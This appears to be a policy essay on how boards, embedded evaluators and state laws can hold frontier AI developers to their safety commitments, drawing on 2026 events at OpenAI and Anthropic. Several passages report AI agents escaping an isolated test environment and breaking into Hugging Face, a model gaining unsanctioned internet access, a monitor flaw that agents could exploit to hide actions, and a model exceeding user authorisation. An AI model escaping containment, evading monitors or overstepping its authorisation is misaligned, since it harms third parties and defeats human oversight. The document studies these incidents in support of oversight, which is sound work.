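A committee needs to hear about a model early. If it first sees the test results in launch week, the company will already have booked the computing power and told its customers, so a refusal will cause a crisis. A review in launch week is also too late for dangers that arise during training.

A board with this power also needs time to think, and AI developers have been leaving less of it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes a July 2026 memo in which OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models at a much faster pace and that release cycles had "come down greatly". Directors with other jobs will struggle to keep up unless somebody prepares the evidence for them.

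A board's power to stop a release depends partly on who informs it of the dangers. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, the legal researcher Caputo (2024) points out that OpenAI's board learned about dangers from the Safety Advisory Group and from the company's Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks. The chief executive controlled who sat on both. If the team found a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board was supposed to be a check on the chief executive, but it relied on his appointees to know when to act. OpenAI's 2025 framework kept the appointment method Caputo had criticised.

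Caputo would give the safety staff some of the protections of an independent government agency. The Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself from interest on the securities it holds. At an AI developer, the board would ratify the members of the safety group, nobody could dismiss them for giving unwelcome advice, and their budget would come from a fund that didn't depend on the company's growth. He concedes that this would slow the company down and use money that could go towards beneficial products. A protected group could also be wrong for years, and managers would find it hard to replace. But without some protection, members who expect to lose their jobs for saying no will learn to give conditional approval instead.

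#### The override cost

Even a well-informed and secure committee needs managers to obey it. Suppose a company would gain $600 million by releasing a model now, as in the earlier example of a broken pledge, and its safety committee orders it to wait. If the managers can release the model anyway and lose nothing, the order hasn't changed the choice they face. The committee's power to stop the release is then only a pledge by the managers to obey, and they still decide whether to keep it.

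Let C be the override cost, which is what managers lose if they go ahead against the committee, and let G be the gain from going ahead. If managers care only about money, they obey when

C ≥ G

Bad publicity might bring C to $500 million, which isn't enough to make the managers wait. A committee whose objections stay secret can't rely on bad publicity. If a state could also take the company to court and cost it another $400 million on average in penalties and delay, C would be $900 million and the managers would wait.

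They could still avoid the committee without openly defying it, by replacing its members before it voted or by releasing the model without asking. The figures below are again invented.

| Way around the committee | Loss | Chance of the loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model against its order | $900 million | 1 | $900 million |
| Replace its members first | $700 million | 1 | $700 million |
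| Release the model without asking | $1.5 billion | 0.3 | $450 million |

Managers will choose the cheapest way around the committee. Here, releasing the model without asking has an expected loss of $450 million and brings in $600 million, so they will do that. Doubling the penalty for open defiance would make no difference. If the committee had its own staff inside the company and the chance of discovery rose to 0.5, the expected loss would be $750 million, and none of the three ways around it would be profitable. If a rival's launch then raised G to $900 million, however, the managers would gain by replacing the committee's members or by not asking them.

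Something like the case in the third row happened at Microsoft and OpenAI, whose joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve major releases of their most powerful models. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the test, then confirmed it and said the board had approved the work later. An approval given after the public had started using the model couldn't have protected those early users. The test may well have been harmless, but the companies had set up the board to consider that question before a release.

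### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had ordered them to. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier because they thought the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no further security measures.

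The reporters saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously, and it isn't clear that the monitoring they wanted would have prevented the breach. The messages still show who had the power to decide. Other employees told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. The power to stop the tests belonged to executives with a launch date to meet, not to the two employees who saw a danger.

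The Safety and Security Committee's power over releases was of little use here, because the models were still in testing. The committee could have demanded a report on the monitoring, and the full board could have ordered changes, but only if the warning had reached them. Staff who can't stop a test therefore need a direct way to reach the people who can. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations but leaves the company to investigate them.

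### The pauses of August and September

After the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then assessed each job before letting it resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. This pause lasted two weeks and applied to the latest models OpenAI meant to release, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI paused the training because of the breach and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

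Altman presented the pause as OpenAI's own decision. He said it was in line with the company's commitment to step in when its models' abilities outpaced its ability to make them safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. The report mentions no committee that required the pause. Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026) reports that Brockman told a Bloomberg podcast in September that either Chen or the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, actually decided where research computing power went. These executives could therefore slow a project without asking anyone to use a right to stop it.

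OpenAI had promised in the framework that if a model reached the Critical level, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August, with Astra already close to the threshold. The managers who would have had to obey the halt were also writing the standard that would end it. They did not necessarily write a lax standard, but the rule could be no stricter than they chose to make it.

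OpenAI said the August measures had caused significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Many research jobs were still waiting for more secure systems in mid-August. Brockman called the changes "very painful". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

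It is harder to say what OpenAI would have done without its framework and committee. A company whose agents have just attacked another company has reasons to stop and check its systems, whatever it has promised. A second attack could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and government orders. The breach alone could explain why OpenAI stopped some activities, though the framework may have influenced which ones.

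In another incident, on September 20, a model in training got limited access to the internet despite OpenAI's precautions. The company later disclosed that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

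The "we" in that condition is OpenAI. Somebody's power to halt training is incomplete if the managers decide when the halt ends, because they could restart the same afternoon and say they were now confident. OpenAI waited 11 days, so it probably did real work in that time, but outsiders can't judge whether it waited long enough without knowing what the safeguards were and who tested them.

OpenAI said in a November essay that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The company also complained that it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Its claim of a disadvantage is believable because developers release models so often, but OpenAI gave no figure in the reported passages, and it was arguing for shared standards that would spare cautious companies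 this disadvantage.

The decision to delay a large training run at Anthropic in November looks even more like one person's. Amodei may have consulted the board and its safety and risk committee, but he decided that the delay would end when he was satisfied with progress, which suggests that nobody else had ordered it.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what a user had authorised and telling the user what it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain describes the trade-off behind this. Developers want a model to keep trying when a task gets difficult, but a persistent model may be more willing to do things nobody allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier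 models.

Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had raised. Neither report mentions an order from the Safety and Security Committee. At least three explanations fit: managers may have decided without the committee, consulted it and agreed, or held the model back because they expected the committee to refuse. In the third case, the committee would have succeeded without leaving a public trace. OpenAI's November post cites the decision as an example of its safety process but does not make clear which explanation is right.

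Before the July breach, executives had put the schedule ahead of employees' warnings about testing. It is still encouraging that, two months after the breach, they gave up a planned release because of what researchers had told them. But they may have had less to gain from releasing than usual. OpenAI had started selling GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a leading product, and the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump about the dangers of their models.

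Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the choice to take more time a good one. She said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that the developers were locked in a race, and asked whether the public could trust a company to think about the risk properly with a competitor "breathing down their neck". A decision by managers can't establish that trust, because the same managers may decide differently when a rival is ahead.

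### Who tells the committee about danger

The committee relies on information from inside OpenAI, so changes in the company's safety staff can strengthen or weaken it even if its formal powers stay the same. Several such changes took place in 2026.

In July the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left after a reorganisation that combined safety with research. According to PYMNTS, which cited a report by Wired, the safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, and Jain runs safety systems under her. Chen argued that this would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. He may be right, since people who join a project at the beginning can change its design, while a separate safety department often sees only the finished model. But the head of safety systems now reports to Glaese, who is also responsible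 for research progress, and bad news has to go through her before it reaches the chief executive or the board.

Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team is disputed. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had done so at the end of July, shortly after the breach. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) first relayed the newspaper's account, then added the denial and an admission that the outlet should have asked OpenAI for comment beforehand. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

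Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Constantin thinks the important change is that no single team sees all the risks together. OpenAI could answer that Jain sees them all, but the Safety and Security Committee now depends heavily for an overall view on one manager, who also speaks for the company about its releases. Caputo's plan to protect the Preparedness team would be hard to carry out if nobody could say for certain who belonged to it.

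Paul Christiano's appointment to the committee on 9 September suggests the opposite. He is a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the training of models on human feedback, and he has worked on AI safety for many years. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, though he stressed that these figures were subjective. He didn't think OpenAI or the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he wrote that companies might have to slow development, among other things.

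In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a member like Christiano raises the chance that the committee will understand a model well enough to make its own choice. He can also tell when managers have left out an important test, which a general or a lawyer might miss. But he can't do all the committee's work, and he knows only what the company shows him. The second pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra both came within three weeks of his appointment. He may have influenced them, but the September incident had given managers their own reason to act.

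Christiano wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, it is too early to give the committee much credit for 2026.

### The October dismissals

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They responded with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third advisory body. They argue that their sudden dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or to work with outside safety organisations.

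The researchers say that several accusations were circulating about them, which they deny. They say they were not the source of a leak to The Information about new model designs, and they believe they stayed within their jobs when they dealt with outsiders. Korbak was the technical contact for METR in its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI was still working out its rules for such contacts. Balesni was arranging commitments between companies, and says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email because IT had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and she reported it within minutes.

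OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to the three researchers' safety concerns, according to Reporter.gr, citing CNBC. The company also said it agreed with the letter's basic principle about keeping advanced models open to monitoring.

The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential material, and it may not be free to publish all it knows about former employees. The researchers were also writing in their own defence. But all three had publicly called for slower development or warned about dangerous models the month before, so colleagues might understandably suspect a connection.

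The dismissals can weaken the committee even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three. A researcher who finds a problem that could delay a valuable model may keep quiet if she believes they lost their jobs for raising such problems. The committee would then have no chance to use its power. Publishing clear rules, as requested in the letter, would reduce this danger because staff would know which conversations were safe. The committee can also help without halting any model. It can demand information from managers, so it could ask for the full file on the dismissals.

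The letter also asks OpenAI not to go ahead with developments that make its models harder to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers read it for signs of trouble. A new design might make a model more capable but hide its reasoning. By the time such a model was ready for release, the company would have already paid to train it and would have the most to gain from releasing it. A committee that wanted to prevent this would need the power to refuse the design before training began, but its formal power over that decision is less clear than its power over releases.

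Staff may also be able to make it harder for managers to override the Safety and Security Committee, since their threat to resign helped to defeat the board in 2023. If a few hundred researchers were ready to leave because managers had defied the committee, its orders would be much harder to ignore. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for pacing the frontier. Signing a petition takes much less courage than resigning, and after October some of the signatories may have become more careful about both.

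## The right to inspect: auditors and embedded evaluators

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but most of what it knows about a model comes from people who work for the managers it oversees. An outsider with a right to inspect the company could report what those people leave out. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such outsiders. Anthropic has since come much closer to keeping that promise, but neither company has announced that an inspector can halt a release.

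### What an inspector can do

An inspection right lets its holder examine a developer's models, records or staff. Its value depends on five features:

- Who chooses the questions. A company that sets them can steer an evaluator away from its weakest point.
- What the evaluator can see. This may be only a finished model, or it may include training data, internal messages and the people who built the model.
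- Who may publish. An evaluator who needs the company's consent is closer to a consultant.
- Who may redact, which means removing confidential passages before publication.
- Whether a finding can block anything, such as a release or the next stage of training.

A weakness in one feature of an inspection arrangement can cancel a strength in another. For example, an evaluator who is free to publish but sees only the files the company selects may end up repeating the company's account.

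Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models before release through external interfaces, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) still described outside assessments as evaluations of frontier models. Such tests can reveal what a model does but not whether its developer monitors it properly during training, whereas an embedded evaluator can examine the developer too.

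Inspection gives evaluators information but leaves the release decision with managers, who can read an alarming report and release the model anyway. It can still make a developer keep its pledge, because it raises p, the chance that somebody discovers a breach. For a breach to become public, the evaluator has to look into the right promise, see the evidence and be free to report it. If each of these is 80% likely and they are independent, the chance that a breach becomes public is only about 51%.

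An evaluator can also inform someone who does have the right to stop a release. A warning that reached OpenAI's committee beforehand would be more useful than the same warning in a public report two months after the release. GovAI therefore recommends clear escalation mechanisms, which are agreed ways to take urgent findings to people who can act on them.

### METR's summer at OpenAI

The nonprofit METR has done more of this work than most organizations. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated how the agents had coordinated the attack.

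The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. The gaps may have been accidental, but a less experienced team might have missed them and drawn its conclusions from incomplete records.

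OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report that METR and Redwood published in August. The two groups also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and praised the access they eventually got. But OpenAI could influence the report even without requesting changes. The groups admitted that their worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

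In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors the company's agents. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

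OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary in October. The company could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

If the patches work, the pilot is a good example of inspection changing what a company does, since OpenAI fixed weaknesses that its own staff had left open. But patching software is much cheaper than delaying a model, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want the monitors to work, so the pilot doesn't show what managers would do with a finding that threatened a launch.

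### What Altman promised and what OpenAI signed

Altman matched Amodei's promise on 12 September, using the phrase "employee-like access". According to Reuters, Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

That month, OpenAI also said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that developers could protect sensitive information. These conditions are reasonable, but they already gave the company a say in what "employee-like" would mean.

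On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, are the easiest to compare with the promise. The table draws on Mowshowitz, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

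| | The promise in September | Apollo's terms in November |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | "Employee-like access" to internal systems | Material on agreed claims, models and periods; conversations with staff whom OpenAI authorises; no internal Slack messages |
| **Length** | Continuing, as the former OpenAI researcher Mikita Balesni understood it | Four months, for a team of six |
| **Publication** | "Editorial independence" | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions, but restrictions on using what staff say |
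| **Redaction** | The company may protect sensitive information | OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| **Disputes** | No procedure reported | Apollo may explain publicly how a redaction limits its conclusions; no outside arbiter reported |

The rules about staff depart furthest from the promise. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

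These rules would probably discourage the people an evaluator most needs to hear from. Two employees had warned OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. If Apollo had been there under the current terms, those employees could have spoken to it freely only if OpenAI had approved them in advance. After three safety researchers were dismissed in October, few employees would want to ask permission to report a problem.

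The other agreements are narrower still, or serve a different purpose. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a much broader survey. METR will also assess OpenAI's monitoring if the two can agree on the scope. Transluce has six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI uses to check how its models behave after training, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

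Mowshowitz considers all four organisations credible choices and is glad that the assessments are happening. But he calls the access "nothing like employee level" and points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious gap for anyone who hopes inspection will make developers keep their pledges. Apollo might assess its four claims about deceptive models very well and never learn that managers had skipped a test OpenAI's framework required.

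OpenAI responds that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. In a statement to NPR, reported by Boise State Public Radio, the company said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. The assessors will see unreleased models, source code and training data, which outside testers rarely saw before.

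The lack of standards is a weaker excuse because Anthropic had agreed to broader access a month earlier. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back quietly. Korbak has reason to be angry with OpenAI, but even without his judgement, it is clear that a four-month project with an approved list of colleagues is not what an employee gets.

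### What Anthropic did about its promise

Anthropic's terms were in doubt until shortly before it announced them. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications on 5 October. One of Reuters' sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted in its talks with some evaluators. Anthropic said that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

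The evaluators had some leverage. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for this work, such as independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Anthropic could have found a more compliant evaluator, but a report by an unknown firm would have convinced fewer people.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have offices at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, usually, the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*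 adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what the passage contained.

METR's position is unusual even at Anthropic, which is developing three levels of access for evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR has the highest level of access. The nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has the lowest level, though Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights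 later.

Amodei's promise therefore gave at least one evaluator a real right to inspect Anthropic and publish its findings. It is less clear how much Anthropic would have done without the promise. METR published the results of a high-access review of the company on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work, so the review must have begun by 20 August, more than three weeks before Amodei's essay. The promise probably did more to improve METR's day-to-day access and publication rights than to make Anthropic willing to let it in.

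### What METR found at Anthropic

The 11-week review examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models had not reached the threshold.

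In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

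Some of the evidence came from staff interviews and informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. OpenAI's new assessors could not easily collect such evidence because they have no Slack access and mostly talk to people OpenAI has chosen.

The public can't check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from this report, a broader right than it had described in October. It said it was removing details that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, explain which conclusions depended on the redacted material, and state its main findings.

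The redactions are a loss, but Anthropic's reason for them is plausible. Details of how to speed up AI research could worsen the race that Amodei says he wants to slow, and the evidence showing how dangerous the acceleration is may also be what competitors most want. No publication rule can fully resolve this conflict, but Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the unredacted report and say whether it agrees.

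The report still persuaded people. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it had led many to expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, sooner than before. METR's reputation partly substituted for published evidence. METR had earned part of that reputation by disagreeing with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

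METR can say publicly that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold, but Anthropic decides whether it has and what to do about it. METR's findings are a good reason for the delayed training run and the 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November, and they may have influenced both. But Amodei was already arguing for a slower pace in September.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The one-page accord sets out four safety measures, including internal controls, a board committee and independent outside evaluation. It is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Reuters notes that it did not specify how the outside reviews should work.

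The accord therefore leaves all five features of an inspection right to the companies. One signatory could give an auditor six months and access to every training run, another could pay a consulting firm to read its policies, and both could claim to have kept the accord.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each linked their evaluators to the accord. In its November announcement, OpenAI said only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the accord, and Altman had promised embedded evaluators 17 days before anyone signed it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* therefore goes too far in treating the statement as an admission that political pressure forced the company to act.

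Mowshowitz finds it more revealing that OpenAI mentioned the accord rather than Altman's promise. He thinks the November agreements may well satisfy the accord, though they fall short of employee-level access. If so, the accord has given OpenAI an easier standard to meet, and a vague joint promise made at the White House can replace a more exact one that a company made alone.

The accord might do more at companies whose chief executives made no such promise in September. Those companies have until the end of 2026 to find an outside auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI already have board committees for safety, so the accord's call for one changes little for them.

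### Evaluators who need the company's goodwill

The main objection to all these arrangements is that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donors, including public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still can't do its work unless the companies give it access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so.

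METR's conduct only partly supports the objection. It let concern about future invitations affect its report on OpenAI, but it has openly disagreed with Anthropic at least twice, and Anthropic gave it more access after the first disagreement. Dependence may affect tone and emphasis more than main conclusions. A softer tone could still do considerable harm if it led a board or regulator to overlook a serious finding.

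Income is a bigger problem with some of the other evaluators. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Faculty, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, is the AI business of Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to a joint effort on new safeguards. Accenture could survive the loss of that partnership, but Faculty staff who write a harsh report might expect their parent company to disapprove.

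Goodfire's case is harder to judge. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Turning down that much money is good evidence of independence, though Goodfire may hope for another offer.

More evaluators would weaken any one company's hold over them, but few are available. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers. To protect trade secrets, the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a rule might prevent leaks, but it would worsen the shortage and leave fewer people able to compare companies' practices.

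### What a clean report is worth

A second objection is that a favourable report may reassure people more than it should. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. AI evaluators often have to help develop the rules they check against, whereas financial auditors can use established ones.

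An inspection's scope matters as much as its method. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 20% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and that an evaluator would find the flaw 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean report then reduces the chance of a flaw to about 9%. If the agreed scope covers only a quarter of the places where the flaw could be, the evaluator would find it only 15% of the time, and a clean report would reduce the chance only from 20% to between 17% and 18%. Either report would equally reassure people who read only the headline. If managers used the second one to justify a release they would otherwise have delayed, the inspection would have made things worse.

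Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial remedy, in which the developer makes specific safety claims and evaluators publicly try to confirm or refute each one. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this pattern with four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that researchers could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Readers can see which claims Apollo tested, and Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess, but readers will still need to ask what OpenAI chose not to claim.

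Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. OpenAI and Transluce plan an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would partly address this concern by including information on how test results affect release decisions. That could show whether managers act on bad results, which is harder to learn from testing a model.

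### Illinois and California

Laws can reduce this dependence, because a company that has to admit an auditor can't threaten to withdraw the invitation. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. If METR and Redwood had been investigating OpenAI under a legal mandate, they would have had less reason to worry about scaring off other developers. But requiring an audit doesn't by itself settle who picks and pays the auditor, and an auditor who wants next year's contract may be as careful not to offend the company as an evaluator who wants to be invited back.

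An annual audit may also be too slow. According to The Indian Express, METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training had finished between July and October. A company could train a model, use it to build the next one and stop using it between annual audits. GovAI recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The 2028 start is also a weakness, because OpenAI hopes to have an AI system that can do AI research by March of that year.

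The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law required, and would have given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register makes it easier to identify and exclude dishonest auditors, but it doesn't give anyone the right to enter a developer's offices. The bill would matter most alongside a law that ordered audits.

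SB 813, also from California, would have rewarded developers for accepting inspection instead of requiring it. In its 2025 form, the state would have approved private organisations to certify developers' safety measures, and certified developers would have had some legal protection when people sued them for harm. The certifiers could have updated their standards faster than a legislature.

Certifiers might compete for customers by asking easier questions unless the state was ready to withdraw their approval. A mistaken certificate would also do more damage than a mistaken report by METR, because injured people would find it harder to win in court. Legal protection lowers L, what a company loses when something goes wrong, so SB 813 would have made developers more careful only if certification required more care than they already took for fear of lawsuits.

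## Enforcement by states and courts

Outside evaluators can't work at a developer unless managers let them in, and a safety framework lasts only as long as managers choose to keep it. A state can make these arrangements harder to abandon by passing a law that punishes a developer for breaking its own framework, attaching conditions when a company needs the state's consent, or suing. California has used all three on OpenAI.

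### Laws that hold a developer to its own framework

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

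The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, and manages models that only its own staff use. The law lets the company decide these matters, so even a lax threshold can comply. The company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 makes breaches easier to discover. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Employees who work on these risks can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger to a superior, the attorney general or a federal authority. The protection doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside safety groups.

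As amended, New York's RAISE Act follows the same model and applies from January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have found a release unlawful even if the company had fully followed its own framework. The prohibition was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

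The European Union's AI Act imposes duties that don't depend on what a company has promised. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. One way to comply is to follow a code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign it write a safety framework with their own criteria for acceptable risk, send it to the European Commission's AI Office, and agree not to proceed with a model that fails those criteria. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

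| | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Who writes the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Publish a framework and follow it | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | The company |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Publish a framework and follow it | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The company |
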